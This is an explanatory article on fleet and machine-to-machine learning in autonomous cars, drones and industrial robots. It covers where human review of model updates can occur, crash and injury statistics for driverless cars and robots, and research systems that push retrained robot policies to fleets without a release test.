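# Autonomous cars, drones and industrial robots, and the risks of updating them through machine-to-machine learning

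## What does it mean for deployed machines to learn from one another?

Machine-to-machine learning means changing one machine's behaviour with data, labels, model updates or skills that other machines produced. Engineers call it fleet learning when many machines contribute to one shared model and all receive the updated version. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues), the record of a 2024 seminar of safety and machine-learning specialists, classes cars, drones and industrial robots as autonomous systems, meaning machines intended to run for long periods without human intervention, perceive their surroundings and adapt to change.

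*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a training run in which 96 two-armed robots, all controlled by one shared model, packed phones for a working day. Each robot put a manual, a cable, a charger, a case and a phone into a box and closed the lid. When a robot failed, for example by misplacing the charger, an operator marked the attempt as a failure and reset the table. Software then took up to three seconds of the recording from just before the attempt ended, searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, and gave those moments more weight in retraining. The retrained model went back to the fleet the same day, so robots that had never made that mistake also began to act differently. Success at the task rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data.

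### Policies, weights and messages

The change in that run was to the policy, the learned function that turns what a machine senses into what it does. *Learning from Fleet Experience* writes it as π_θ(A | o, g). Given an observation o (camera images and joint positions) and an instruction g, the policy π assigns probabilities to short sequences of actions A. The subscript θ stands for the weights, the numbers inside the trained model that determine its behaviour. Retraining changes θ and can leave the arms, the cameras and the instruction as they were.

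New weights usually reach a machine through an over-the-air update, which delivers software or weights over a network. *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how data from cars goes to the manufacturer, is used in retraining, and returns to cars on a large scale through these updates. The brief warns that corrupted data would spread the same way. The phone-packing robots didn't need a download, because cloud servers ran the policy and sent them only the actions. Changing the weights on the servers was enough to change what the robots did.

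The notation also helps to separate learning from ordinary communication. Suppose one car warns another of ice on a bend. The warning becomes part of o, and the second car slows down because its policy already has a response to ice. Its weights stay the same, and once the warning lapses it drives as before. If the manufacturer instead retrains the model on data from the first car's skid, θ changes, and every car that receives the new weights may brake differently on cold mornings, even on roads where no car ever sent a warning. A shared map of icy bends that cars keep for months is an in-between case, because it alters driving for a long time without changing the policy. It is still closer to a message than to learning, since deleting the map restores the old behaviour.

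Learning proper can pass between machines by several routes:

- Fleet learning: units upload records of what they did, and a central trainer updates one model for all of them.
- Federated learning: each unit trains on its own data and sends model changes, not the data, to a trusted centre that merges them, as the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes.
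- Peer-to-peer learning: units exchange what they have learned directly, with no centre.
- Machine labelling: one model's outputs serve as the correct answers when engineers train another.
- Distillation: specialist policies, each good at one task, generate the examples that train a general policy.
- Skill transfer: a unit receives a finished skill that a different unit learned.

### How much the machine does alone

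How much a changed policy matters depends partly on whether anyone can overrule it. For cars, the usual vocabulary is the six levels of automation in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering society wrote with ISO, the international standards body. At Level 0, a person drives. A Level 1 feature (driver assistance) handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature (partial automation) handles both, but the driver still has to watch the road and the feature, and correct it. At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task while a person stays ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system drives within set conditions and deals with its own failures, so no one has to be ready to take over. Level 5 is the same without the set conditions.

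These levels apply to the feature in use rather than to the whole car, so one car can operate at Level 2 on one road and at Level 4 on another. They also reflect the role that the design gives the person, so someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. Emergency braking and lane-departure warnings don't count as driving automation, because the first acts only briefly and the second only informs the driver. The document sets no performance requirements, so calling a feature "Level 4" doesn't mean that it drives well.

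Driverless operation can still involve people. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In one of its examples of remote assistance, a Level 4 vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a person elsewhere sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. That person only advises the vehicle, which still does the driving, whereas a remote driver steers and brakes in real time.

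Three categories of drone are enough here. A person on the ground steers a remotely piloted drone throughout the flight. A supervised drone flies its own route while a person watches and can take over. An autonomous drone completes the flight without anyone who could realistically take over in time, because nobody is watching or one person is watching too many aircraft.

The everyday categories for industrial robots, by contrast, mostly describe how close the robot comes to people. A caged robot works behind a fence and stops when someone opens the gate. A collaborative robot shares a workspace with people and keeps its speed or force low. Mobile robots carry goods across floors that people also walk on, and humanoid robots have a roughly human build so that they can work in places designed for people. A robot in any of these categories may run a learned policy or repeat a programmed path,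 so anyone judging the risk of an update needs to know what decides the robot's movements as well as who can come within its reach.

The "set conditions" of Level 4 are the system's operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather, hours and other conditions in which engineers designed it to work. One of SAE International's examples is a driverless truck that collects parts at a seaport and takes them along prescribed roads to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day. Such limits matter even more when a machine has learned its policy. The National Academies describe a drone-racing policy, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score), that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the track was changed slightly, the human champions won easily. The drone was not faulty, but its training had not covered the new course.

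When a system cannot continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a stop at the roadside. A Level 4 car that loses its main electrical supply must get there by itself, on backup power. In a Level 3 car with a burst tyre, the driver pulls onto the shoulder. The wording is not yet settled. A 2026 proposal to amend the draft UN regulation on automated driving, listed by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of the draft's tables. For other machines, the safe state can be hard to identify. A drone with a draining battery cannot stop and wait in the air, and an arm holding a heavy part should not simply go slack.

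### Five points at which a person may review an update

A person may review the process at five points after one machine records data and before another changes its behaviour: the choice of data, labelling, the training objective, release, and activation on the receiving machine.

Either a person or software can choose which records the machines learn from. In *SOP* (2026), a fleet-learning system from the robot maker AgiBot, software compares the model's recent training errors on fresh data and on stored demonstrations, and uses the comparison to adjust the mix. The designers set limits of 20% to 80% fresh data for each task, but nobody picks the individual records.

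**Labelling.** In the phone-packing run, human operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and the fleet finished about 24 attempts a minute outside the lunch break. A success label records that the phone ended up in the box, so a clumsy success gets the same mark as a clean one unless the success criteria distinguish between them.

The **training objective** is the quantity that retraining is meant to raise or lower, and people normally set it before the run begins. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), a team largely from AgiBot, gave a reward of 1 when an attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. *Learning from Fleet Experience* instead made the recorded actions from successful attempts more probable. Both objectives depend on the success label, so they omit anything the label omits, such as how close an arm came to a bystander.

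**Release** is the decision to let machines run the new weights. Wang and colleagues automated it. Their central trainer sent a new policy to 16 robots every 50 training steps, and their published algorithm goes straight from the training step to deployment, with no test or approval in between. A test at this point could catch a policy that performs worse than the one it replaces. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that after training with eight robots, success at phone packing and at assembling a stool fell below that of the starting policy. The paper suggests that a small fleet may collect too narrow a range of successes to match the failures it encounters.

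**Activation.** A machine that has received new weights still has to start using them. Robots in *SOP* typically fetch the latest version within seconds to tens of seconds and switch to it at a safe boundary, such as between two attempts, so the policy never changes halfway through a task. A car might wait until its owner has parked and agreed to the update.

Supervising a robot at work is different from checking an update before the robot runs it. Operators in the 96-robot run monitored safety, and those working with Wang and colleagues could take control of a robot during a task. But a person who takes control is reacting to weights that the robot is already running.

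"Without direct human review" can thus mean that no person is involved at any one of the five points, so two people who use the phrase may be talking about quite different systems. From here on, it mainly refers to release, and means that no person examines evidence about the new weights before machines run them. If a carmaker's software selects and labels nearly all the training data but its engineers test and approve each version, the carmaker has human review in this sense. The 16-robot system had no such review, even though people were standing around the robots.

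### Frozen models and online learning

A person can review a release only if there is a finished version to review. A frozen model provides one because its weights do not change between approved releases. The manufacturer may continuously collect data and retrain in the background, but the machines in service keep the old weights until a replacement arrives. Online learning changes a model while it is in service. Wang and colleagues argue for it because the older cycle of collecting data, training and then deploying cannot use new experience right away. On four long tasks, such as making tea or packing shoes, their system scored 0.79 on average after training on stored data alone and 0.91 after online training with a four-hour limit. That is a sizeable gain, though human graders scored each step and the developers ran the comparison on their own robots.

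In practice the two shade into each other. A robot in *SOP* runs fixed weights for the length of an attempt, so it has a frozen model for a few minutes at a time. During online training, Wang and colleagues updated only the part of the policy that generates actions and froze the part that interprets images and language. Nor is more frequent replacement always better. With 16 robots packing phones, *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports 75.0% success when the fleet received new weights every 100 training steps, 86.7% at every 500, and 80.0% at every 1,500. (With 120 trials for each setting, chance could account for the difference between the last two figures.)

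Frequent replacement leaves less time for testing. A phone-packing attempt takes two to three minutes, so 120 trials take four to six hours of robot time, not counting the time needed to reset the tables. The whole training run lasted just under eight hours, including lunch. The researchers would have needed many more robots for testing, or far fewer versions, to give every intermediate version the same test as the final one.

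## Why does removing the human driver, pilot or operator raise the stakes?

A driver corrects a car's mistakes, including those introduced by a software update. Removing the human operator from a machine therefore removes a late, informal check on its updates. If an update makes a driver-assistance feature brake for shadows, the driver presses the accelerator and perhaps switches the feature off. A driverless car with the same fault keeps braking for shadows until someone at the company notices the pattern.

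Removing the human also removes someone who can notice that something is odd. Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised the US road-safety agency NHTSA, describes this loss in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. Robotaxis from Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operation in 2023, drove through active firefighting scenes and over downed power lines. A firefighter had to knock out one car's window to move it. Nearly all human drivers would recognise a downed power line, even though few have ever encountered one. Remote staff can partly compensate, but only while they are connected to the cars. When 20 Cruise cars lost contact with their operations centre, they caused a huge traffic jam and trapped a motorist among them.

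A pilot standing within sight of a drone may hear a helicopter before any camera shows it, and a worker beside a robot sees a colleague reach in for a dropped screw. When the drone is over the horizon, or nobody is watching the robot, sensors have to detect the helicopter or the colleague.

The person could also stop the machine and choose where it stopped. In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi started a left turn along a feasible path, then braked hard in the middle of the intersection because its software predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, which was physically impossible at the Prius's speed. The Prius hit the robotaxi, injuring passengers in both cars. A human driver might also have misjudged the gap, but would probably have kept going once halfway across. Even a deliberate safety stop can do harm. Cummings points out that a stopped car can block an intersection for hours and hold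 up ambulances.

Removing the human can also change who is responsible for safety. Governments have long licensed drivers under one set of rules and approved vehicles under another. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, argues in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that this division no longer fits when the vehicle's software does the driving. A company can take over the driver's legal liability, but it doesn't face the risk of injury that a driver takes by running a red light. With drones, one pilot may be responsible for many aircraft while watching hardly any of them. Responsibility changes least with industrial robots, because the employer is responsible for workplace safety with or without a safety cage around the robot.

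### Waymo's crash record

In the one case with good data, driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers, although the points above might suggest the opposite.

That case is Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison and the company's own. It covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and mileage from the same areas, with more weight given to the districts where Waymo drives most. Of the eleven crash types studied, collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction relative to human drivers. Those that injured someone were 96% less frequent than the benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

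Waymo has since extended the count to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026, and reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. The method is the same, but no journal has reviewed the newer figures.

Waymo's 82% reduction depends partly on how it calculates the human benchmark. About a third of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The weighting by district also affects the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the rate that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, calculated from police reports for the wider urban area.

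The Institute's own study is therefore a useful check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint awaiting peer review, counts only the driverless crashes that a reasonable person would have called the police about, and does not adjust the human figure for unreported crashes. The researchers read the written account of each crash that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged that 78% of the 736 crashes did not meet that test. The rest included 64 crashes in Waymo's roughly 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

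| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Waymo car runs into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another vehicle runs into the Waymo car from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Side-on or angled collision | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
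| Collision with a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |

The judgement about calling the police is subjective, but it is consistent with a separate field in the data, which shows police involvement in 16% of the crashes coded "no", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 68% of those coded "yes". Waymo's advantage also varies by city. Its rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher in Austin, where the figure is based on two crashes.

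Averages can hide a shift of risk from one group to another, so the ITF wants like-for-like comparisons alongside the simple ones. The Institute's data suggested that risk might have shifted to cyclists, but this was based on three crashes, too few to draw a conclusion. Waymo's larger count has 9 cyclist injury crashes, compared with 65 expected from its benchmark.

Some of Waymo's advantage in injuries has little to do with driving, because in 31 of the 64 crashes the Waymo car was empty. Jang (2026) estimates this effect across all driverless operators in a single-author preprint, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. Among crashes above a severity threshold, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with someone aboard raises the 28% to 44%, which closes about 42% of the gap. Having nobody aboard to injure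 is still a real benefit, unless empty cars add traffic. The human data also include drunk and distracted drivers, so these studies compare Waymo with a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver.

Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare Waymo's rate with that of human drivers. Human drivers in the Institute's study had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have had 1.1 in Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but so would a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers about a third of the time. Over Waymo's longer record, human drivers would have had about six, but Waymo's published figures combine deaths with serious injuries. It reports 55 fewer such crashes than the benchmark, a 95% reduction, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. This is strong evidence that Waymo has fewer serious crashes, but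 it is only indirect evidence about fatal ones.

### Tesla and the limits of US crash reports

None of this applies to other companies. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat, which was after the Institute's study period. A later study would still lack the mileage data it needs, because US companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Nobody outside Tesla can therefore turn its reported crashes into a driverless crash rate, so there is no sound basis for calling the service safer or more dangerous than Waymo's, or than a human driver.

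The reports have other weaknesses. Companies had redacted parts of nearly all the written accounts that Teoh and colleagues read, and some accounts completely. Several firms may report the same crash, which is partly why 1,692 records were reduced to 977 incidents. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting, so that change alone could cause a later fall in reported crashes. Companies also label driverless trips differently. Jang found that selecting crashes with "none" as the operator, the obvious way to find driverless cars, returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from any other company, because Cruise entered a remote operator instead.

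The companies also write the crash accounts themselves. Jang had a language model classify each crash from the wording of these accounts. In 26 crashes, the point-of-contact data indicated that the driverless car had hit the other party, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang therefore used the contact data to estimate who hit whom.

Without the missing mileage, researchers can still compare the kinds of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, though not how often they crash. Jang finds that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human drivers' crashes, and that single-vehicle crashes also make up a smaller share. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit the other vehicle. These findings fit Waymo's results, but Waymo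 accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes in the comparison, and a fleet could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash far too often.

### Robots without a cage

Data on industrial robots are more limited and older. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health searched the country's register of workplace deaths and found 41 involving robots between 1992 and 2017 (*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States*, 2023). Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the deaths. In 78%, the robot struck the worker. In many of these cases it was moving under its own power, probably during maintenance.

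*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot accidents in the reports of amputations and hospital admissions that US employers filed from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54, mostly severing fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. Neither study counts the hours people worked near robots, so neither gives a rate.

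Maintenance features so heavily because a cage protects everybody except the person who has to go inside it. Take the cage away, and an ordinary worker on the floor is in something like the technician's position, without the technician's training. The replacement is usually a sensor that slows or stops the arm when someone comes too close. Engineers calculate "too close" roughly as follows:

S = v_h (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s

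Here S is the separation at which the robot must begin to react, v_h is the person's walking speed and v_r is the robot's speed. The sensor and controller take t_r to respond, and the arm then needs a time t_s and a distance d_s to stop. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1 metre per second, which responds in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. S is then 0.89 metres, before any margin for error. If retraining doubles the arm's speed and its brakes are no stronger, S grows to 1.92 metres, and a sensor still set for the old distance would trigger too late. A speed limit outside the learned policy prevents this, provided the update does not change the limit.

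Mobile robots make the risk harder to assess because the danger zone moves with them, often among people whose jobs have nothing to do with robots. Cutting the power, which is generally assumed to make a machine safe, can make a humanoid robot dangerous. Many of them stay upright only by constantly adjusting their balance, so an emergency stop can drop a machine as heavy as an adult onto whoever is next to it. The injury data end before companies had put many humanoids into factories, so for now this concern is based on engineering rather than recorded injuries.

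### Drones over people and near other aircraft

The hazard to people on the ground is the number of crashes per flight hour multiplied by the area a crash sweeps and the number of people per unit of area. A hypothetical drone that crashes once in 10,000 flight hours and sweeps five square metres would hit an average of 0.02 people per crash over a district with 4,000 people outdoors per square kilometre, or two people per million flight hours. The same crash would hit five people on average in a concert crowd with one person per square metre.

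A pilot who sees a drone failing can steer it towards an empty car park, where it is less likely to hit anyone. An autonomous drone can carry a population map, but the map may not include a school sports day held that afternoon. Even a small drone can injure someone. A two-kilogram drone that falls 30 metres lands with nearly 600 joules of energy, ignoring air resistance. In two of its categories, the Federal Aviation Administration's rule on flying small drones over people limits injury to what a rigid object would cause by transferring about 15 or 34 joules. A drone that flexes or glances off a person transfers only part of its energy, but 600 joules is far above both limits.

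Pilots have traditionally avoided collisions by watching for other aircraft and keeping clear of them. In September 2017, a small drone hit a US Army Black Hawk helicopter near Staten Island, New York. National Transportation Safety Board investigators found that the drone's operator had flown it about two and a half miles away, out of his sight, and did not know about the collision until they contacted him. Because a person was still flying the drone, the accident shows what can happen when only the pilot's view is lost. Automatic systems can detect the position signals that many aircraft broadcast, which may work better than looking, but they need another way to detect aircraft that send no signal.

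However, the helicopter landed safely, and the drone had no one aboard. When a drone inspects a power line in place of a helicopter crew, it removes the people most exposed to a crash and adds a smaller risk for those below. It is hard to say whether this is a good trade in general, because the standard US rule for small drones requires pilots to report serious accidents but not hours flown. Tesla's safety is hard to judge for the same reason, because accident counts mean little without a measure of use.

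### Does human error move to the design office?

Cummings argues from the robotaxi crashes that human error has moved from the end of the chain of events, on the road, to its beginning, in the code, where it is hidden and harder to deal with. She also disputes the industry's often-repeated statistic that drivers cause 94% of crashes. In its report, NHTSA described the driver's error as the last event in the causal chain and warned against treating it as the cause, so removing the driver doesn't eliminate 94% of crashes.

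Her best example is from March 2023, when a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to predict where the rear would be, and had rejected laser sensor readings that placed it correctly. The cause was a flaw in the model rather than a tired or distracted driver. The flaw was there before the car left the depot, and every other car running the same version had it too.

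But "moved" can suggest that the amount of error stays the same, which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's crash rate, a third of the human one. Cummings also wrote, in 2023, that self-driving cars suffered about twice as many rear-end collisions as human-driven ones. For Waymo, at least, the Institute's later figures indicate a lower rate than for human drivers, although the interval for being hit from behind just reaches parity. Copying can also improve safety. Once engineers have corrected the bus model, every car can receive the correction, whereas no single update can correct a million drivers who follow too closely. The ITF recommends building on this advantage with formal procedures, like those in aviation, for all operators to learn from each incident.

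The argument still holds for faults that have not yet appeared. Human drivers also share weaknesses, such as drink and fatigue, but they vary in how and when they fail, and even on a bad night most of them get home safely. Cars running identical software will tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same unfamiliar scene. Such a fault adds nothing to the crash rate until the conditions that trigger it occur, and then it may affect many cars at once. Waymo has recalled software across its fleet more than once. Retraining adds another source of faults, because a mislabelled recording or an unlucky mix of data can introduce one even when no programmer has made a mistake.

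The same fleet can therefore have a lower average crash rate and a larger worst case. The average comes from the conditions its cars have met so far, while the worst case depends on what all of them would do in conditions they haven't met. Waymo's 271 million miles are good evidence about how its cars drive in Phoenix and Los Angeles. But the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snow, so those miles are almost no evidence about what several hundred cars would do on the same morning after a heavy snowfall.

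## How does experience from one machine change the behaviour of others?

When a robot drops a charger, it leaves a recording of what its cameras captured and how its arms moved. The recording affects other robots only after a person or a program turns it into a learning signal, which indicates what the model should do more or less often. A program called the trainer then adjusts the shared weights to fit the signal. The update may also have to pass a check, called a release gate, before other machines run it.

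### Central retraining on fleet records

Central retraining is the simplest form of fleet learning. Each car's model stays fixed between versions, so the carmaker can check each new version before release as strictly as company policy and the law require.

Retraining robots only on their successes can make them worse at the same task. *Learning from Fleet Experience* applied central retraining to five tasks, including packing phones, folding T-shirts and plugging in phone chargers. When the researchers switched off the search for successes that resembled failures, and let 16 robots learn equally from all their successes, the retrained model packed phones correctly in 64.2% of trials, down from 79.2% before retraining.

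With the search switched on, the same fleet size reached a success rate of 86.7%. Trimming the retrieved clips to the matching moments, without the extra second of movement on either side, reduced it to 57.5%. Nobody would have identified the harmful settings by looking at them in advance. Trials of the finished models exposed them, and a release gate is meant to catch such problems.

### SOP: ten robots and three hours

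AgiBot's *SOP*, published in January 2026, removes the wait between versions. Ten two-armed robots shared one model. Four restocked grocery shelves, three folded laundry and three assembled cardboard boxes. The model had already learned from about 160 hours of recordings of these tasks. Each robot ran the latest version of the model it had and, after each attempt, uploaded the whole recording to a replay buffer, a store from which the trainer repeatedly draws examples. If a robot was about to fail, a person could take control, and their movements went into the same buffer.

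The trainer gave the three task families equal weight and mixed new recordings with older human demonstrations. For each task, a formula set the share of new material:

ω_on = exp(α·l_on) / (exp(α·l_on) + exp(l_off))

Here ω_on is the share of examples that come from new recordings, l_on and l_off are the model's average errors on new and old examples over the last 200 training steps, and α is a number above 1 that favours the new ones. For instance, with α at 1.5 and errors of 0.4 on new examples and 0.2 on old ones, 60% of the examples are new. The trainer therefore concentrates on whatever the model currently reproduces badly. A recording may be hard to reproduce because the scene is unfamiliar or because the person who took over moved oddly, and the formula treats both cases the same way.

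AgiBot tried two ways of turning the examples into new weights. HG-DAgger, a form of imitation learning, makes the movements in the corrections more probable. RECAP, a form of reinforcement learning, estimates how well an attempt is going and uses that estimate to favour actions that turned out better than expected. HG-DAgger did better, by the widest margin on groceries. Every 25 training steps, the trainer published about 780 megabytes of changed weights, which robots loaded between attempts. Because all ten robots used the same model, a correction made at a grocery freezer also changed the weights used for folding shirts.

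After three hours, the imitation version succeeded in 94%, 96% and 98% of attempts in the three task families. Grocery restocking had 200 test attempts and each of the other tasks had 50. A 96% success rate over 50 attempts means two failures, which is compatible with a true failure rate of about 1% to 13%. About 70% of the grocery items in the test also appeared in a typical training session, so the grocery result is weaker evidence of how well the robots handle unfamiliar items.

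There is still a good case for learning on the job. In a comparison that used half of the original training data, another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised the success rate on grocery tasks from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of fleet learning raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. People who record demonstrations in advance have to guess which mistakes a model will make, whereas robots at work make those mistakes and can learn from them. Using more robots also helped. After three hours, one robot reached 80.5% and four reached 92.5%. Four robots took 72 minutes to reach 80%, compared with 174 minutes for one.

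AgiBot's public account of *SOP* is less precise than the research paper. It gives the delivery time for new weights as "within minutes", while the paper gives seconds to tens of seconds. It also describes more than 36 hours of operation without human intervention, while the paper claims 36 hours of continuous laundry folding and box assembly "without degradation". The paper's claim is weaker, because a person could have stepped in occasionally without the robots' performance getting worse.

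### Learning While Deploying: learning from failures as well

Wang and colleagues built on the same delivery system in May 2026, using 16 robots on eight tasks. Four robots handled four kinds of grocery work. The other twelve were split evenly among brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes, which usually take three to five minutes each.

Before any live learning, the model trained on 652.5 hours of stored recordings. About 337 hours were human demonstrations and 128 were attempts by earlier models, including failures. In the remaining 188 hours, people had deliberately explored ways the tasks go wrong. Four hours of live work then added about 60 robot-hours of recordings. The trainer drew roughly half its examples from these new recordings, so by the end it sampled each new hour about eleven times as often as each old one. Early in the session, when there were few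 new recordings, the ratio was far higher.

Because the only reward came at the end of a successful attempt, the system also had to work out which of several thousand movements deserved the credit. A second model, the critic, learned to estimate how likely an action was to lead to eventual success. During live learning, its target for each short sequence of actions was:

y = r + γ^H · Quantile_τ[V(s′)]

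Here r is the reward, and H is the length of the action sequence, 30 control steps or one second. V(s′) is the range of scores that the critic gives to recorded actions in the next situation, s′, and the quantile picks one score from that range. With τ at 0.9, for example, 90% of the scores lie at or below the chosen score. The target is optimistic because it assumes that the robot will take one of the better recorded actions. When the scores are widely spread, the system lowers τ, which makes the target less optimistic. This helps guard against errors in the critic's scores, but it does not make an arm slow down near a person.

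The discount γ, set at 0.9999 per control step, makes later success worth slightly less than earlier success. A reward of 1 at the end of a four-minute task is worth only about 0.49 at the start, so the critic gives higher values to faster completion. On the long tasks, the robots finished about 24 seconds sooner on average than under the starting policy, which Wang and colleagues attribute to fewer hesitations and retries.

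The trainer then shifted the policy towards actions that the critic scored highly, with a penalty for moving too far from a fixed reference policy. The penalty limits how much behaviour can change, whether the change is safe or unsafe. The buffer stored human interventions as ordinary experience, marked by how the attempt ended.

| Training method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
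| Imitation of demonstrations (starting policy) | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| RECAP, two rounds of collecting and retraining | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| HG-DAgger, with human corrections | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, stored data only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, with live learning | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Wang and colleagues describe the 0.95 as an average success rate, but it combines two kinds of score. Grocery attempts were scored as either successes or failures. On the long tasks, graders marked each step and gave half a mark if it needed a second try or had a minor flaw. A robot that completed six of seven steps perfectly but never served the tea would score 0.86. The 0.91 for long tasks is therefore an average share of the available marks, not the percentage of tasks that ended well. The ranking of the methods is probably still sound, because they were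 all marked the same way.

### What stands between new weights and the robots

Neither AgiBot system, as published, checks how a new version of the model behaves before sending it to the robots. *SOP* streams new weights to every robot straight from the training step, as do Wang and colleagues. In both projects, people tested the model at the end, after robots had already worked with earlier versions.

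These systems have many checks on the files they transfer. *SOP* stores either a complete recording or none of it. Wang and colleagues number each snapshot of the data and retry failed downloads, and in a profiled run of 1,604 attempts, every recording taken in during steady operation reached the trainer. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, if a robot's control program crashes and restarts, it discards any late action computed for the old scene, so that the arm does not respond to a situation that no longer exists. These checks help the right data reach the right robot intact, but they would not detect that a policy had become worse at a task such as pouring hot water.

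The loop is also fast. In the same profiled run, a recording typically took 41 seconds to reach the trainer, and new weights took 38 seconds to reach a robot. One robot's experience could begin to affect the others in about 80 seconds, plus training time and the wait for their current attempts to finish. A single recording will rarely shift the weights much, but a mistake repeated across many recordings could, for example if operators accepted overfilled cups as successes all morning.

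Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety during execution. That may be reasonable in an experiment with staff standing by. But in its public account of the work, AgiBot looks ahead to homes, stores and factories, where the training data would come from everyday use and the people nearby would be customers or residents.

### Why correcting a robot is not reviewing a model

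Suppose an operator sees a robot miss its grip on a carton, takes control and puts the carton on the shelf. The operator has judged one movement in one scene, but training on the correction changes weights that the robot uses in every scene. The operator cannot see what else has changed and has not been asked to judge it, since the operator's job is to rescue the attempt. By the time the correction affects the robots, they are running a version that did not exist when the operator acted.

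Even competent corrections can produce a worse model. In tests by Wang and colleagues, HG-DAgger scored 0.60 at brewing tea, compared with 0.64 for the policy it started from. They think this is probably because people correct the same mistake in different ways, which gives the model inconsistent examples. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, which also used human corrections to prepare its starting policies, found that corrections from a single robot could lower success on the three harder tasks. The model may have learned the quirks of one workstation and one operator. Adding robots generally helped, but on stool assembly the largest fleets did worse than smaller ones. The researchers suspect that people could not watch and correct so many robots well, although changes in the data may also have contributed.

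Having a person watch each new version at work is still useful protection if they can stop the robot in time, but they see only the situations that arise during that shift.

People's role in these systems has also been shrinking. In *SOP*'s imitation version, people supplied corrected movements. Wang and colleagues' system kept the corrections but could also learn from failures in which nobody intervened. The 96-robot run in *Learning from Fleet Experience* completed 9,834 attempts and, once live learning began, used only success-or-failure labels and no corrections. The next step, which *SOP* names as a research goal, is models that judge success themselves. People could then have no role in either providing the learning signal or releasing updates.

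### A large model that teaches a small one

A vehicle can also learn from a model that runs only in the cloud. *AdaptAV* (Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues, 2026) pairs a small object detector on the vehicle with a large one in the cloud. The small detector processes a camera image in about 5 milliseconds on the vehicle's computer. The large one would take 130 milliseconds on the same computer, which is too slow for driving, but it is much more accurate. On street images from Waymo's public dataset, the large detector scored 52% and the small one 23% on a measure that penalises both missed objects and false alarms.

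The vehicle compresses and uploads its video. In the cloud, the large model marks the cars, people, bicycles and signs, and these marks serve as the correct answers for retraining the small model. Software also picks the images, because a car waiting at a red light produces hundreds of nearly identical ones. The best of three selection methods kept a frame whenever an object entered or left the view. After each batch of images, the retrained model goes back to the vehicle. Zhu and colleagues describe no test or approval before that happens.

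The small model, trained on Waymo's images, scored 49% for detecting cars in those images but only 0.6% at first on a different set of driving videos. Retraining on the new data raised the score to nearly 60%, and a single pass was enough to restore much of the loss. The drop was so large, and the recovery so quick, that unfamiliar streets are perhaps not the only cause. Differences in cameras or labelling conventions may explain part of it.

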